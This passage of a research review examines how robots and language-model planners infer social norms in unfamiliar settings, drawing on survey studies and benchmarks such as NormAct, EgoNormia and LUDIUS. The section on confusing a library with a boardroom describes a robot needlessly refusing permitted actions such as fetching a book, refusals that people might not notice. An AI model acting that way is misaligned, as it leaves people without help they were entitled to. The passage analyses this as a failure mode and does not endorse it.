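The high acceptance rate for prohibitions may partly reflect confusion. Malle and colleagues measured how well people distinguished a scene's own norms from imported ones, using a statistic called d′ that is 0 when people cannot tell them apart. It was 1.44 for prescriptions but only 0.50 for prohibitions. They conclude that people accepted imported prohibitions partly because prohibitions apply more widely and partly because they had trouble telling which ones belonged to the scene. The free lists are better evidence that prohibitions recur, because nobody suggested the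 answers. It is therefore reasonable for a robot in a new place to keep the prohibitions it has encountered in several other settings, but to treat its prescriptions as local until someone confirms them.

### Copying the most similar setting

These figures come from eight deliberately distinct scenes, and norms should carry over better between similar settings. In *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, Price (1974) grouped situations by how similarly people rated the same behaviors in them. The situations formed four clusters, and so did the behaviors. Some clusters of behaviors were appropriate only in particular clusters of situations. A robot that could identify a new setting's cluster could use norms from the other settings in that cluster.

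However, Price formed the clusters from ratings, and the robot has no ratings for a new setting. It would have to judge similarity by something else, such as appearance. But appearance can mislead. The two bathrooms that Pepper visited looked very different, while a reading room and a boardroom can look alike, since both can contain people sitting around a table with papers. Names can mislead too, since Malle and colleagues point out that formal and informal restaurants have different norms.

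A robot that borrows norms should at least lower its confidence in them. In the Dempster-Shafer format, it could multiply the support for and against a norm by a weight w:

[α, β] becomes [w·α, 1 − w·(1 − β)]

The learned interval for talking in the library was [0.27, 0.64]. With a weight of 0.5, a robot that copied it to a museum would store [0.135, 0.82], which still leans slightly against talking but leaves much more room for correction. Choosing the weight is the hard part, because it should depend on how similar the museum's norms are to the library's.

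### Reusing norms for roles

A new setting often contains familiar roles. A boss and an employee who meet in an elevator are still boss and employee, so a robot that knows what people expect of this relationship might predict some norms for the elevator without a survey.

Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for this idea in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. They had 423 Americans rate how far 20 relationships ought to involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating, on a scale from −100 to 100. For a boss and an employee, hierarchy averaged 85 and reciprocity 29, while for roommates, hierarchy averaged −4 and reciprocity 87. Separately, 15 trained judges rated how much various actions would weaken each of these four functions, without considering whether the actions were wrong.

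Together, the ratings predict that actions that weaken hierarchy, such as failing to show deference, will seem worse from an employee toward a boss than between roommates. Earp and colleagues asked 1,320 other people how wrong 12 such actions would be in ten of the relationships. The predictions were very accurate, and better than those based on kinship, social closeness or how much the two people depend on each other. Relationships with similar expectations also had similar patterns of wrongness, so copying norms from the most similar relationship may work better than copying them from the most similar room.

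The second group consisted of new people, but the first group had already rated all ten relationships. A robot would need the same kind of ratings for a relationship new to it, such as a museum guard and a visitor. The statements also had the form "Person A does X to Person B," so the study does not test whether a relationship has the same norms at work as at a party.

Tomic and colleagues' simulated robots reused norms in a new place, a factory yard, but only after the researchers had matched the abstract roles to what was in the yard.

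### Judging an action by what people dislike about it

People object to some actions for similar reasons everywhere, for example because they are loud. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova asked their participants how far each of the 37 behaviors is loud, is aggressive, takes up space and is pleasurable. The first three can impose costs on bystanders, and the last is a benefit to the person doing it. The correlations with overall appropriateness were:

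| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Loud | −0.36 |
| Takes up space | −0.47 |
| Aggressive | −0.71 |
| Pleasurable | 0.70 |

The researchers reversed the scores for the three costs and averaged all four qualities into an index, which explained 62 percent of the variation in overall appropriateness. A one-point increase on this five-point index was associated with a rating 1.83 points higher on the 0-to-9 scale.

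An index like this could help a designer estimate ratings for an unsurveyed action, such as a robot's vacuuming. It doesn't help with a new setting, because each behavior has only one value for all settings. Talking is equally loud in a library and a boardroom, so the index gives the same prediction for both. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova recognize that an action's effects depend on where it happens. Shouting usually disturbs people, but it can also warn them of danger.

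The later survey of 90 societies addresses this by asking about each behavior in each situation. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2025) asked participants what someone who disapproved of the behavior would see as its main problem. Participants could answer that it is vulgar, is inconsiderate, lacks sense or has some other problem, or that no one would disapprove. They tended to call kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and to say that reading a newspaper at the movies lacks sense.

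The researchers then computed how much each concern depends on the situation, as the share of its variation that differences between behaviors do not explain:

| Concern | Share that depends on the situation |
|---|---|
| Vulgar | 9% |
| Inconsiderate | 60% |
| Lacks sense | 79% |

This suggests which parts of a norm a robot can apply in a new setting. If people find an action vulgar in the settings the robot knows, they will probably find it vulgar in a museum too. But the robot has to reassess whether the action would bother anyone or serve a purpose there. These two concerns could explain the contrast between the library and the boardroom. Talking disturbs people reading in a library, but a meeting requires it. Walking around disturbs a meeting, but library visitors have to do it to reach the shelves.

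Within each behavior, the share of people who answered "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense" correlated with the appropriateness rating at −0.95. There are two problems with using this correlation to predict norms in new settings. First, people rated the concerns in the same situations as the norms, so the researchers were fitting known settings, not predicting new ones. Second, people could also answer that no one would disapprove. Since vulgarity hardly changes with the situation, more answers of "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense" mostly mean fewer answers of "no one would disapprove," which is close to asking about appropriateness a second time.

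To use this approach in a museum, a robot would have to estimate the concerns from the scene. It could measure how loud an action is and detect whether people nearby are listening to a guide, but it would also have to know that they mind the noise.

Concerns carry over well between communities. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) divided 90 societies into two halves by their moral values. The two halves largely agreed on which behaviors raise which concern, with correlations of 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. Societies differ in how much weight they give each concern. A model built from the concerns and these weights accounted for 88 percent of the variation in 150 everyday norms across the 90 societies. This is promising for a robot that moves to another country but stays in familiar kinds of places.

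### Asking a pretrained model

A language model can estimate the norms of a museum without any ratings from museums, and it isn't limited to adding up separate effects. Strimling and colleagues gave the models no ratings in the prompt, so in that sense all 15 situations were unsurveyed. GPT-4.5's estimates still explained 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings. That figure isn't directly comparable with the estimate of a third to three fifths for averaging, because it includes differences between situations as well as within them. But a model that ignored interactions probably couldn't have done so well if interactions are as large as the split-half results suggest.

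GPT-4.5's worst errors also involved particular pairings of behavior and setting rather than whole settings. Its ten largest errors were spread over seven of the 15 situations, and in some situations the errors went in opposite directions. For one's own room, it rated running 2.9 points too high but waving to a friend much too low. A designer could not correct such errors by making the model stricter or more lenient about a whole setting.

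People who know similar places can help estimate the norms of a setting no survey covered. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, had six models and 320 people estimate the average American ratings. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one, in which people gave only their own opinions. The models still clearly beat the average person, and many people gave extreme ratings even though they were supposed to estimate an average. But people's errors differed from one person to the next, so averaging their estimates helped a great deal, whereas averaging several models helped little. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best, so a designer working on a new museum could combine a model's estimates with guesses from a small group of people. This is not strictly transfer, but it is much cheaper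 than a full survey.

A new community is harder for the models than a new setting. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

### Why a random split overstates transfer

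Researchers usually test a model on randomly held-out examples. If they held out a fifth of the 555 American combinations, about 30 of the 37 behaviors for each situation would remain in the training data. The model could learn from them how strict a church is, and probably also that it is stricter about noise than about sitting still. A good score would show only that the model can fill gaps in settings covered by its training data. NormBank's test has the same weakness.

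The American ratings show how much the choice of what to set aside can matter:

| What differs between the two sets of ratings | Correlation across the 37 behaviors |
|---|---|
| The people (by gender, age, education or ideology) | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| The settings, averaged in groups of seven and eight | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| One new setting against the average of 14 others | roughly 0.60 to 0.76 (estimated) |

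A test on new raters would therefore make norms look almost perfectly stable, even though the same averages would predict the norms in a single new place only moderately well.

A proper test needs held-out settings, and would go roughly like this:

1. Remove every rating, image and description of one setting from the training data, along with any near-duplicate of the setting.
2. Train the model on the other settings.
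3. Give it only what a robot would have on arrival, such as camera images and perhaps the name of the place.
4. Compare its predictions with people's reports from the held-out setting, separately for prescriptions, permissions and prohibitions.
5. Repeat this for every setting, and compare the results with those of simple methods such as averaging over the training settings.

The number of settings matters more than the number of images, because each setting provides only one test of transfer. Karpinski and colleagues have 2,000 images but only six locations, and two of those are large offices. Holding out one large office while training on the other would be an easy test, much easier than holding out the living room.

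The score should also reward a model for correctly predicting how settings differ. In the study of 90 societies, models did well at ordering behaviors within a society but poorly at predicting how societies differ, and a single overall score would hide this. One of the study's measures avoids this by subtracting the average over all societies from each rating and comparing only the deviations. Researchers could do the same with settings by subtracting each behavior's average over the training settings. A model that predicted 0.71 for talking in every setting would then get no credit for that prediction.

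Apart from the forward-transfer score in Karpiński's thesis, the closest thing to such a test comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, who trained models to make exceptions to rules and held out whole scenarios. Training reduced the average gap between GPT-4o's refusal rate and people's by 26.7 percentage points in the training scenarios and by 19 points in the held-out ones, so about 70 percent of the improvement carried over. But the scenarios were policies, such as a spending limit, rather than places.

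Moving from simulated to real scenes also makes failures harder to interpret. If the network that Karpinski and colleagues trained on computer-generated rooms failed in a real kitchen, the cause could be the unfamiliar setting or the unfamiliar look of real images. Researchers could separate the two by testing the network first on photographs of a real office furnished like the simulated ones, and then on the kitchen.

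Pretrained models are hard to test on unfamiliar settings, because nobody can easily remove descriptions of churches and buses from the text they learned from. The American results show that a model can identify a setting's norms without a survey of it, but not without having read about it. A harder test would use a place with unusual local norms that few people have written about.

### What each approach predicts

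The approaches differ most clearly in a case like the boardroom. Suppose that a robot has survey data for the library and many other settings, but none for boardrooms:

| Approach | Talking in the boardroom | Walking in the boardroom |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit lists | No prediction | No prediction |
| Copying the library | Mostly not permitted | Permitted |
| Averaging over settings | The same as anywhere else | The same as anywhere else |
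| Reusing roles | Permitted for participants in the meeting | Depends on the person's role |
| Judging by concerns | Permitted, because it serves the meeting | Not permitted if it distracts people |
| Asking a pretrained model | Whatever its training text implies about meetings | The same |

People accepted talking and mostly rejected walking, so copying the library's norms gives the wrong answer for both. Judging by concerns gives the right answer for both, although it is easy to reason this way after seeing the result.

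For familiar kinds of places in the United States, the evidence favors pretrained models, because they accurately estimated the ratings of hundreds of pairings without survey data. Averages are a reasonable fallback for ordering actions from more to less acceptable, but they miss the contrasts between settings. Concerns and roles better explain why those contrasts exist, and could help a robot in places that text rarely describes. So far, people have supplied the concerns and role expectations, but a robot in a new setting would have to infer both from what it sees.

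## Whether robots lack norms or fail to see which one applies

Pretrained models can estimate how people rate hundreds of everyday actions, yet a robot that runs on such a model may still walk past a line of people to collect a package. It may lack the norm about queueing, or it may have the norm but not connect it with the people in front of it.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If robots lack norms, designers should collect more reports from people. If robots fail to see which norm applies, a longer list of norms won't help, because the robot will overlook the new ones too.

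A robot can fail to see which norm applies in two ways. It may mistake a queue for a loose crowd, which is a context error, or it may perceive the queue correctly but treat it as irrelevant to its errand. Even a robot that knows it should queue may fail to work out where the line ends.

### Errands with an unstated norm

*NormAct* is the most direct attempt to tell these explanations apart. It introduces 550 simulated first-person scenes, 50 for each of 11 kinds of errand. In every scene, the robot can reach an ordinary goal either by following a norm or by breaking it. In one errand, the instruction mentions only a trash bin across the road, and the robot can use the crosswalk or walk straight across. In others, the robot asks for directions near people who are talking, looks for a ball that is in someone's bedroom, or mops a floor with a shared mop.

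The planner, a vision-language model, receives the camera image and a copy in which each object is numbered. It outputs a sequence of actions from a fixed list, such as moving to an object, picking it up, speaking to someone or waiting. The researchers score separately whether the actions reach the goal and whether they follow the norm. They also verified that each scene has at least one plan that does both.

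Three planners (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) attempted every scene, for 1,650 trials in total. Without any hint, they reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials, followed the norm in 24.7 percent, and did both in 20.3 percent. Most often, in 779 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

The researchers then repeated the trials with hints. A reminder of the general kind of norm, such as "Please follow traffic rules," raised compliance to 43.9 percent. Stating the rule itself raised it to 63.8 percent.

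Three more hints were tested only with Gemini 3 Pro. For the first, a program searched NormBank for entries matching the instruction, visible objects and location, and gave the planner the top five. For the second, people described the relevant facts of the scene, such as water running from a faucet, without stating the rule. A small trained model wrote the third.

| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
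|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five NormBank entries | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Reminder of the kind of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from the trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

*NormAct* concludes that finding the relevant evidence in a scene is harder for planners than knowing general norms. The main argument is that the planner complied almost as often when given a description as when given the rule. The descriptions contain no rules, so the planner must already have known most of these norms.

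### How far the comparison supports that conclusion

The comparison is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro knows the norms. It is weaker evidence about why the planner did not use them.

The descriptions hint at what matters as well as reporting what is in the scene. The bedroom description includes an instruction to consider whether to enter. The conversation description mentions that another person nearby seems available, which nearly reveals the right action. Other descriptions are neutral, but even a neutral sentence about a running faucet signals that the faucet matters, and the planner may already have detected the faucet without it. An equally long description of irrelevant objects would have been a useful control, to test whether compliance rises only when the description includes the relevant facts.

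The reminders add no facts about the scene, yet they doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance, which suggests that perception is often not the problem. In roughly a fifth of the scenes, the planner apparently had enough information about the scene and the norms to comply, but did not take norms into account until the prompt mentioned them.

The poor result for NormBank may be due to the search returning irrelevant entries. The researchers did not check whether the five entries were relevant to the scene, and a collection about how people behave in restaurants and casinos may contain little about putting back a mop. The errors in NormBank's entries, described earlier, may have worsened the result.

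The compliance figures also count a robot as following the norm about private rooms if it never enters the bedroom and never picks anything up, even if it makes no attempt to find the ball. The last column of the table is therefore a fairer measure. By that measure, the description produced about three quarters of the improvement that the rule did, compared with more than nine tenths by compliance alone.

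Results for single errands show how different the failures are:

| Errand (all three planners) | Followed the norm, no hint | Followed the norm, rule stated | Did both, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a shared mop | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Washing a used dish | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.7% |
| Staying out of a private room | 0.7% | 71.3% | 47.3% |
| Crossing the road | 37.3% | 38.7% | 29.3% |
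| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 92.7% | 42.7% |

The norms about the mop and the dish both require another action after the robot has reached its goal. The planner determines when the task is finished, so it may stop as soon as the floor is clean or the bread has been eaten. The researchers also chose the norms themselves, and some are debatable. Many people would leave a bowl in the sink for later without thinking they had broken a norm.

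Stating the rule hardly helped in the road-crossing scenario. The planners had been told to use the crosswalk, so they knew the norm and knew that it applied. They probably had trouble locating the crosswalk or planning a route over it. In the conversation scenario, stating the rule made planners more considerate but less useful. In half of the trials, they followed the norm but failed to get directions, even though someone else was free to help.

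Finally, the scenes are synthetic and the planners are no longer the newest models. Real scenes are more cluttered, which would make recognition harder, but newer models may be better at it. The 24.7 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how a current robot would behave in a real home, though the differences between hints may still hold.

### A small model that writes hints

If the planner mainly needs to be told what matters, another model might be able to do this instead of a person. The researchers trained a vision-language model with only 2 billion parameters, which they called NormPredictor, to do so. They generated 1,100 artificial images, 100 for each kind of errand. They then gave GPT-5.4 each image with the correct norm, had it write two sentences linking them, and screened the results by hand. NormPredictor learned to write such sentences from the image alone.

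In the benchmark, the system that supplied the hints also received the goal, but not the norm. It identified the right norm in 67.3 percent of scenes, ranging from 34 percent for queues to 100 percent for giving an elderly person priority. With its hints, Gemini 3 Pro both reached the goal and followed the norm in 46 percent of scenes, up from 19.5 percent.

This shows that software can supply useful hints, but not that it can recognize whatever norm a scene calls for. NormPredictor was trained on the same 11 kinds of errand as in the test, so it only had to pick from 11 familiar norms. For an errand outside that list, it might write a fluent hint about the wrong norm.

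The researchers also withheld the image from NormPredictor, while the planner still saw the scene. The rate at which the planner met both the goal and the norm fell to 15.8 percent, lower than with no hint. They take this as evidence that NormPredictor uses the image. It probably does, but the test exaggerates the effect because NormPredictor had always had an image in training and had never had to write a hint from a goal alone.

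The planner sometimes failed even with a correct hint about the norm. In the bedroom scenes, NormPredictor named the right norm 94 percent of the time, but the planner achieved the goal while following the norm only 16 percent of the time.

### What the error labels can't separate

*NormAct* also sorts failures by cause, using GPT-4o-mini as the classifier. The figures below are percentages of all trials by the three planners:

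| | No hint | Reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not infer the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Gave up the goal or the norm for the other | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |
| All failures | 79.7% | 65.5% | 49.4% |

The remaining failures came from misperceiving people or objects, or from failing to turn a hint into the right action. As hints became more explicit, planners missed the norm less often but had more trouble combining it with the goal.

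These labels don't show whether planners lack norms or fail to see which one applies, because the first label covers both cases. A planner that never learned to queue and one that knows how but didn't see that it should would both be labeled as not having inferred the norm. The labels are also approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample of 120 and agreed with 97, but could see the classifier's answer while checking.

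### When the scene is already in words

Describing scenes in text removes the need to perceive them, so the remaining errors should come from the norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to *NormAct*. In its test, SNIC, someone makes an ambiguous request, such as "hand me the mug" when there are several mugs nearby. The model has to use the relevant norm to choose the right object, presumably a clean mug if the person is serving drinks and a dirty one if they are washing up.

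SNIC has 9,000 such scenes, covering seven norms and two conflicts between norms. Twelve language models, most of them small, chose the intended object 44.1 percent of the time on average. When Abrams and colleagues added a list of all the norms to the prompt, the average rose to 70.5 percent. GPT-4.1, the best model, went from 59.6 to 99.6 percent. The researchers infer that models don't know implicit norms well but can follow them when someone states them.

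GPT-4.1 very likely already had the norm of serving drinks in clean mugs. The list may have helped by identifying which considerations the test was about. In a scene with a clean mug and a mug that belongs to the speaker, a reader could reasonably give priority to either cleanliness or ownership, and the list settles which one has priority.

The human answers support this reading. Abrams and colleagues asked 210 people about 120 hand-written scenes and kept the 51 in which the intended object received the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those 51, people chose only the intended object in 50 percent of their 460 answers, chose it along with other objects in 34 percent, and did not choose it in 16 percent. People would score higher if they had to pick a single object, as the models apparently did, but probably still far below 99.6 percent. Nobody would conclude from these answers that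 people lack the norm about clean mugs, and the models' errors are no better evidence that the models lack it.

The result shows that GPT-4.1 can select the right norm from a short list when the scene is described in words. So the difficulty *NormAct* found probably lies more in reading images, or in thinking of norms at all, than in matching a known norm to known facts.

### Following household rules

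*LUDIUS* tests newer models, but its robot receives the rules in advance. Models control a household robot through simulated weeks, using panoramic camera views, residents' speech and a memory of earlier conversations. One of the six parts of *LUDIUS* covers a Korean family celebrating Seollal, the Lunar New Year, with rules such as serving elders before children. The robot has to complete the request within the rules, so it also fails if it refuses or does nothing.

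These are the shares of the 100 Seollal episodes that each model passed:

| Model | Passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 37% |

Models could have passed some episodes by relying on prior knowledge of Korean customs. Kim and colleagues therefore reversed the rules in 11 episodes, and models still passed in 56 of the 57 cases they had passed before. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol handed an object to an elder with both hands when the family's rule required it, and with only one hand after the rule changed. Gemini 4 Argon had the only failure, because it used up its allowed steps repeatedly searching its memory, not because custom overrode the rule.

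The test included only the 57 of 77 possible pairs of model and episode that had passed under the original rules. It shows that models which can follow a rule can usually follow its opposite, but not how often they would infer an unstated rule. The robot has to notice which of the household's rules applies to a request, which is harder than following the single rule that *NormAct* states. But it chooses from a list of rules that it knows to be in force.

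*LUDIUS* also shows that a technical problem can easily look like ignorance of norms. With a minimal interface, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2 percent of the episodes in three other households. Clearer descriptions and better handling of the robot's commands raised this to 67 percent. Before the change, the model often wrote a suitable reply without issuing the command to speak, so the residents heard nothing and the robot would have seemed rude to anyone watching.

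### Norms in real video

*EgoNormia* is a useful check on the simulations because its scenes are real. It has 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. Models have to choose both the best next action and its justification, and even the best model did far worse than people.

Rezaei and colleagues compared three inputs: the question alone, a description of the clip written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the video frames. Always choosing the same option would score 25.3 percent.

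| Model | Question only | Written description | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not tested |

The descriptions in *EgoNormia* did little for GPT-4o, whereas those in *NormAct* greatly changed Gemini 3 Pro's behavior. *EgoNormia*'s descriptions ran to about 200 words and covered the whole scene, while *NormAct*'s were much shorter and contained only the relevant facts. The results fit the idea that models need help selecting facts more than they need the facts themselves, though the studies differ in other ways, including that *NormAct*'s planner also received the image.

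OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o when given the same descriptions. The descriptions therefore contained more useful information than GPT-4o used. Since o3-mini is a small model, it seems unlikely that it had learned twice as many norms.

Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70 percent of errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 percent to perception. *NormAct* emphasizes visual evidence instead, but the two studies may be describing the same weakness in different words. *EgoNormia*'s category of norm errors includes choosing an action that doesn't suit the situation and giving the wrong norm priority. A model that identifies every object but misses what the objects imply would therefore count as a reasoning failure in *EgoNormia* and as a failure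 to find the relevant evidence in *NormAct*.

They do differ on whether looking up norms helps. Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o five solved examples from the most similar situations in their collection, and its score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 percent. Five random examples raised it only to 41.3 percent, so most of the gain came from matching the situation. More examples can therefore help a model that struggles to identify which norm applies, as long as they show the norm applied in a similar situation.

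### The same stories in words and pictures

In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) compare text and images more directly. They had GPT-4o write 30 short stories about five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room or not littering, and turn each story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models then answered eight questions about each version, including what the norm was and whether anyone broke it.

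The models answered 95.3 percent of the questions correctly from text and 83.6 percent from the comic strips. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 92.5 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 92 to 76.7 percent. Since the norms were the same in both versions, missing knowledge of the norms can't explain the difference.

The pictures were not much harder than the text for people. Two outside readers each checked the stories about one norm, and they matched the researchers' answers 98 to 100 percent of the time for text and 96 percent for pictures. The models' scores fell by about 12 points from text to pictures. However, two readers is a very small sample, and the researchers suspect that some strips did not show the events clearly.

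In both formats, the models had the most trouble with stories in which a bystander punishes others for failing to punish a violation. With text and pictures combined, the median score on these stories was 75 percent, compared with about 96 percent for stories about ordinary violations. Robots rarely need norms about failing to punish, and the models may have had trouble keeping track of who punished whom.

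These questions also made the task easier than the one a robot faces, because they revealed that a norm was involved. *NormAct* gave no such indication until the researchers added a hint.

### Norms that a model can't already know

Models have probably read about all of these norms except the reversed rules in *LUDIUS*. *NormGym* tests models on norms they don't already know. A model joins a simulated community and has to infer its norms from how the other agents behave and what they punish. Current models do fairly well on the tasks themselves, with Claude Opus 5 completing 95.7 percent of them, but are much less reliable at completing them while also following the norms.

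The stronger models do more than copy what everyone else does. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. A robot can't make this distinction from behavior alone, since people who buy ice cream both queue for it and eat it, but only the queueing is a norm.

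### Which shortage each result shows

| Study | What the models most likely lacked |
|---|---|
| *NormAct*, without hints | Attention to norms and to the facts that make them relevant |
| *NormAct*, with the rule stated | A plan that satisfies both the norm and the goal |
| Abrams and colleagues | The designers' view of which norm should decide, not the norm itself |
| Kim and colleagues | Very little, once they had the rules |
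| Rezaei and colleagues | The ability to tell which norm fits or takes priority |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | An accurate reading of the pictures |
| *NormGym* | The norms |

For widely shared norms, the evidence suggests that robots fail to see which norm applies, so another general list like NormBank would probably help little. It would be more useful to show people particular scenes and ask which details decide what a robot may do there, since their answers could train a model to notice those details.

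Local norms are different because a robot has to learn them separately, however well it reads scenes. It won't know that a particular family serves its children before its grandparents until someone tells it or it watches a few of the family's dinners.

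## What goes wrong when a robot mistakes the setting

A robot that knows every norm of a library will still misbehave there if it mistakes the library for a boardroom. This context error differs from the failure in *NormAct*, where planners often overlooked a norm even though the evidence for it was in view. Reminding those planners about norms helped, but a robot that has mistaken the setting would respond to a reminder by following the wrong norms more carefully.

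### Kinds of context error

Malle and colleagues treat misidentifying a context and failing to distinguish two variants of it as one kind of mistake, which a teacher corrects by naming the context. A finer division is useful because context errors have different causes, and some are harder to detect than others:

| Kind of error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The robot takes a library for a boardroom | It talks to people who are reading |
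| Missed variant | It recognizes a patient's room but not that a doctor is present | It interrupts an examination to announce a delivery |
| Threshold between rooms | It stands in the doorway between a library and a boardroom | It switches to the other room's norms too early or too late |
| New setting forced into a known one | A hospital robot on loan to a museum takes a gallery for a hallway | It drives between the visitors and the paintings |
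| Right place, wrong activity | It takes an argument in an office for a chat | It plays a message while two people are arguing |

A room-recognition test that scores only names would count the cases in the patient's room and the office as successes, because the robot names both rooms correctly.

Changes of setting matter because most errands involve several. Malle and colleagues suggest giving each norm set its own decision process, so a nurse assistant fetching medication would switch processes as it moved from the front desk to the hallway to the patient's room. The setting can also change without a door to mark it. Sarathy and colleagues point out that a library contains a checkout desk, restrooms and conference rooms, and that its norms may have a different force in each.

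A classifier that has to pick from a fixed list of settings will label a new setting as one it knows. *D-VLC* (2026), a system for teams of robots in unknown buildings, guards against this by prompting its room classifier to answer "Unknown" if the evidence is ambiguous or no type on the list fits. This helps only when the new place looks unfamiliar. The classifier might still label a museum's reading room a library, even if the museum has stricter rules about touching the books.

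### Too bold and too timid at once

The endorsement rates for the library and the boardroom show that a robot that confuses the two can both do things it shouldn't and fail to do things it should. If a robot in a library does only what most people accept in a boardroom, it will talk, although only 42 percent of people accept talking in a library. It will also refuse to walk, although 91 percent accept walking there. If a visitor asked for a book, the robot would answer aloud but would not fetch it.

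A robot that makes the reverse mistake, taking a boardroom for a library, stays silent when someone at the table asks it a question, and it moves around during the meeting, which only 32 percent of people accept. Most people accept reading and listening in both rooms, so neither mistake affects those actions.

People will probably notice bold behavior before they notice needless refusals. Library visitors may complain about a robot that talks, but a robot that won't move may just look switched off, so a designer who counted complaints would miss many of the refusals. The planner that Malle and colleagues propose could also give these refusals too little weight, because it incurs no penalty for failing to use a permission. Standing still in the library would violate only the mild norm of efficiency, unless the robot also failed to do something people required of it.

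### The cost of each confusion

The expected cost of context errors depends on how often the robot makes each confusion, how far the two norm sets differ and how much harm a wrong choice does:

expected cost = Σ P(i, j) × D(i, j) × K(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of different contexts i and j. P(i, j) is the share of visits in which the robot is in context i but mistakes it for j. D(i, j) is the share of the robot's possible actions that get different verdicts under the two sets of norms. K(i, j) is the average severity of a wrong verdict when the true context is i.

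For the library and the boardroom, majorities disagree about two of the four actions with data for both rooms, so D is 0.5. D is the same whichever room the robot mistakes for the other, but P and K may differ. A robot might often mistake a meeting room for an office but rarely the reverse, and disturbing a meeting might do more harm than disturbing one person at a desk. Averaging the harm can also hide a single disastrous action, such as entering an operating room. A designer worried about this should add up the harm action by action.

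The top-ten lists of norms that Malle and colleagues compiled for eight scenes give a rough idea of how many norms a robot would still get right if it mislabeled the scene. On average, a prohibition on one scene's list also appeared on the lists of 1.05 of the seven other scenes, and a prescription on only 0.125. If a robot confused these scenes at random, the wrong scene's list would contain about 15 percent of the true scene's prohibitions and 2 percent of its prescriptions. Real mistakes should be less damaging, because robots seldom confuse settings as different as a beach and a boardroom, and because people accept many norms that they don't think to list. Still, a robot that mislabels a room will probably have few of the prescriptions that apply there.

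Overall recognition accuracy reflects only how often a robot is wrong, and ignores D and K. Two hospital robots with invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that a patient's room and a break room differ on 60 percent of actions, with an average cost of 5, while a break room and a staff kitchen differ on 10 percent, with an average cost of 1:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
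| Visits with the right label | 95% | 85% |
| Takes a patient's room for a break room | 5% | 1% |
| Takes a break room for a staff kitchen | 0% | 14% |
| Expected cost per visit | 0.150 | 0.044 |

Robot B makes three times as many mistakes as Robot A, but its mistakes do less than a third as much harm. A hospital that chose between them by accuracy would buy Robot A, which does more harm.

### An agent unsure which room it is in

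A context error can also corrupt the norms that a robot learns. Sarathy and colleagues showed this in their 2017 simulation of a walk from a library into a boardroom. They ran two agents with the same algorithm and survey data. One always knew which room it was in. The other was certain at the start and end of its route but unsure near the threshold, and it attributed what it observed there to both rooms, in varying degrees.

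The two agents finished with these intervals:

| Permission | Endorsement rate | Reliable agent | Unsure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Reading, library | 1.00 | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.75, 0.97] |
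| Reading, boardroom | 0.93 | [0.59, 0.95] | [0.73, 0.95] |
| Listening, library | 0.96 | [0.61, 0.98] | [0.77, 0.99] |
| Listening, boardroom | 1.00 | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.76, 0.99] |
| Using computers, library | 0.95 | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Using computers, boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |
| Drinking, library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
| Drinking, boardroom | 0.72 | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.44, 0.81] |

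For talking in the library, the unsure agent's whole interval is above 0.5, so it excludes the true rate of 0.42. The unsure agent was wrong but more confident than the reliable agent, with an interval 0.21 wide compared with 0.37.

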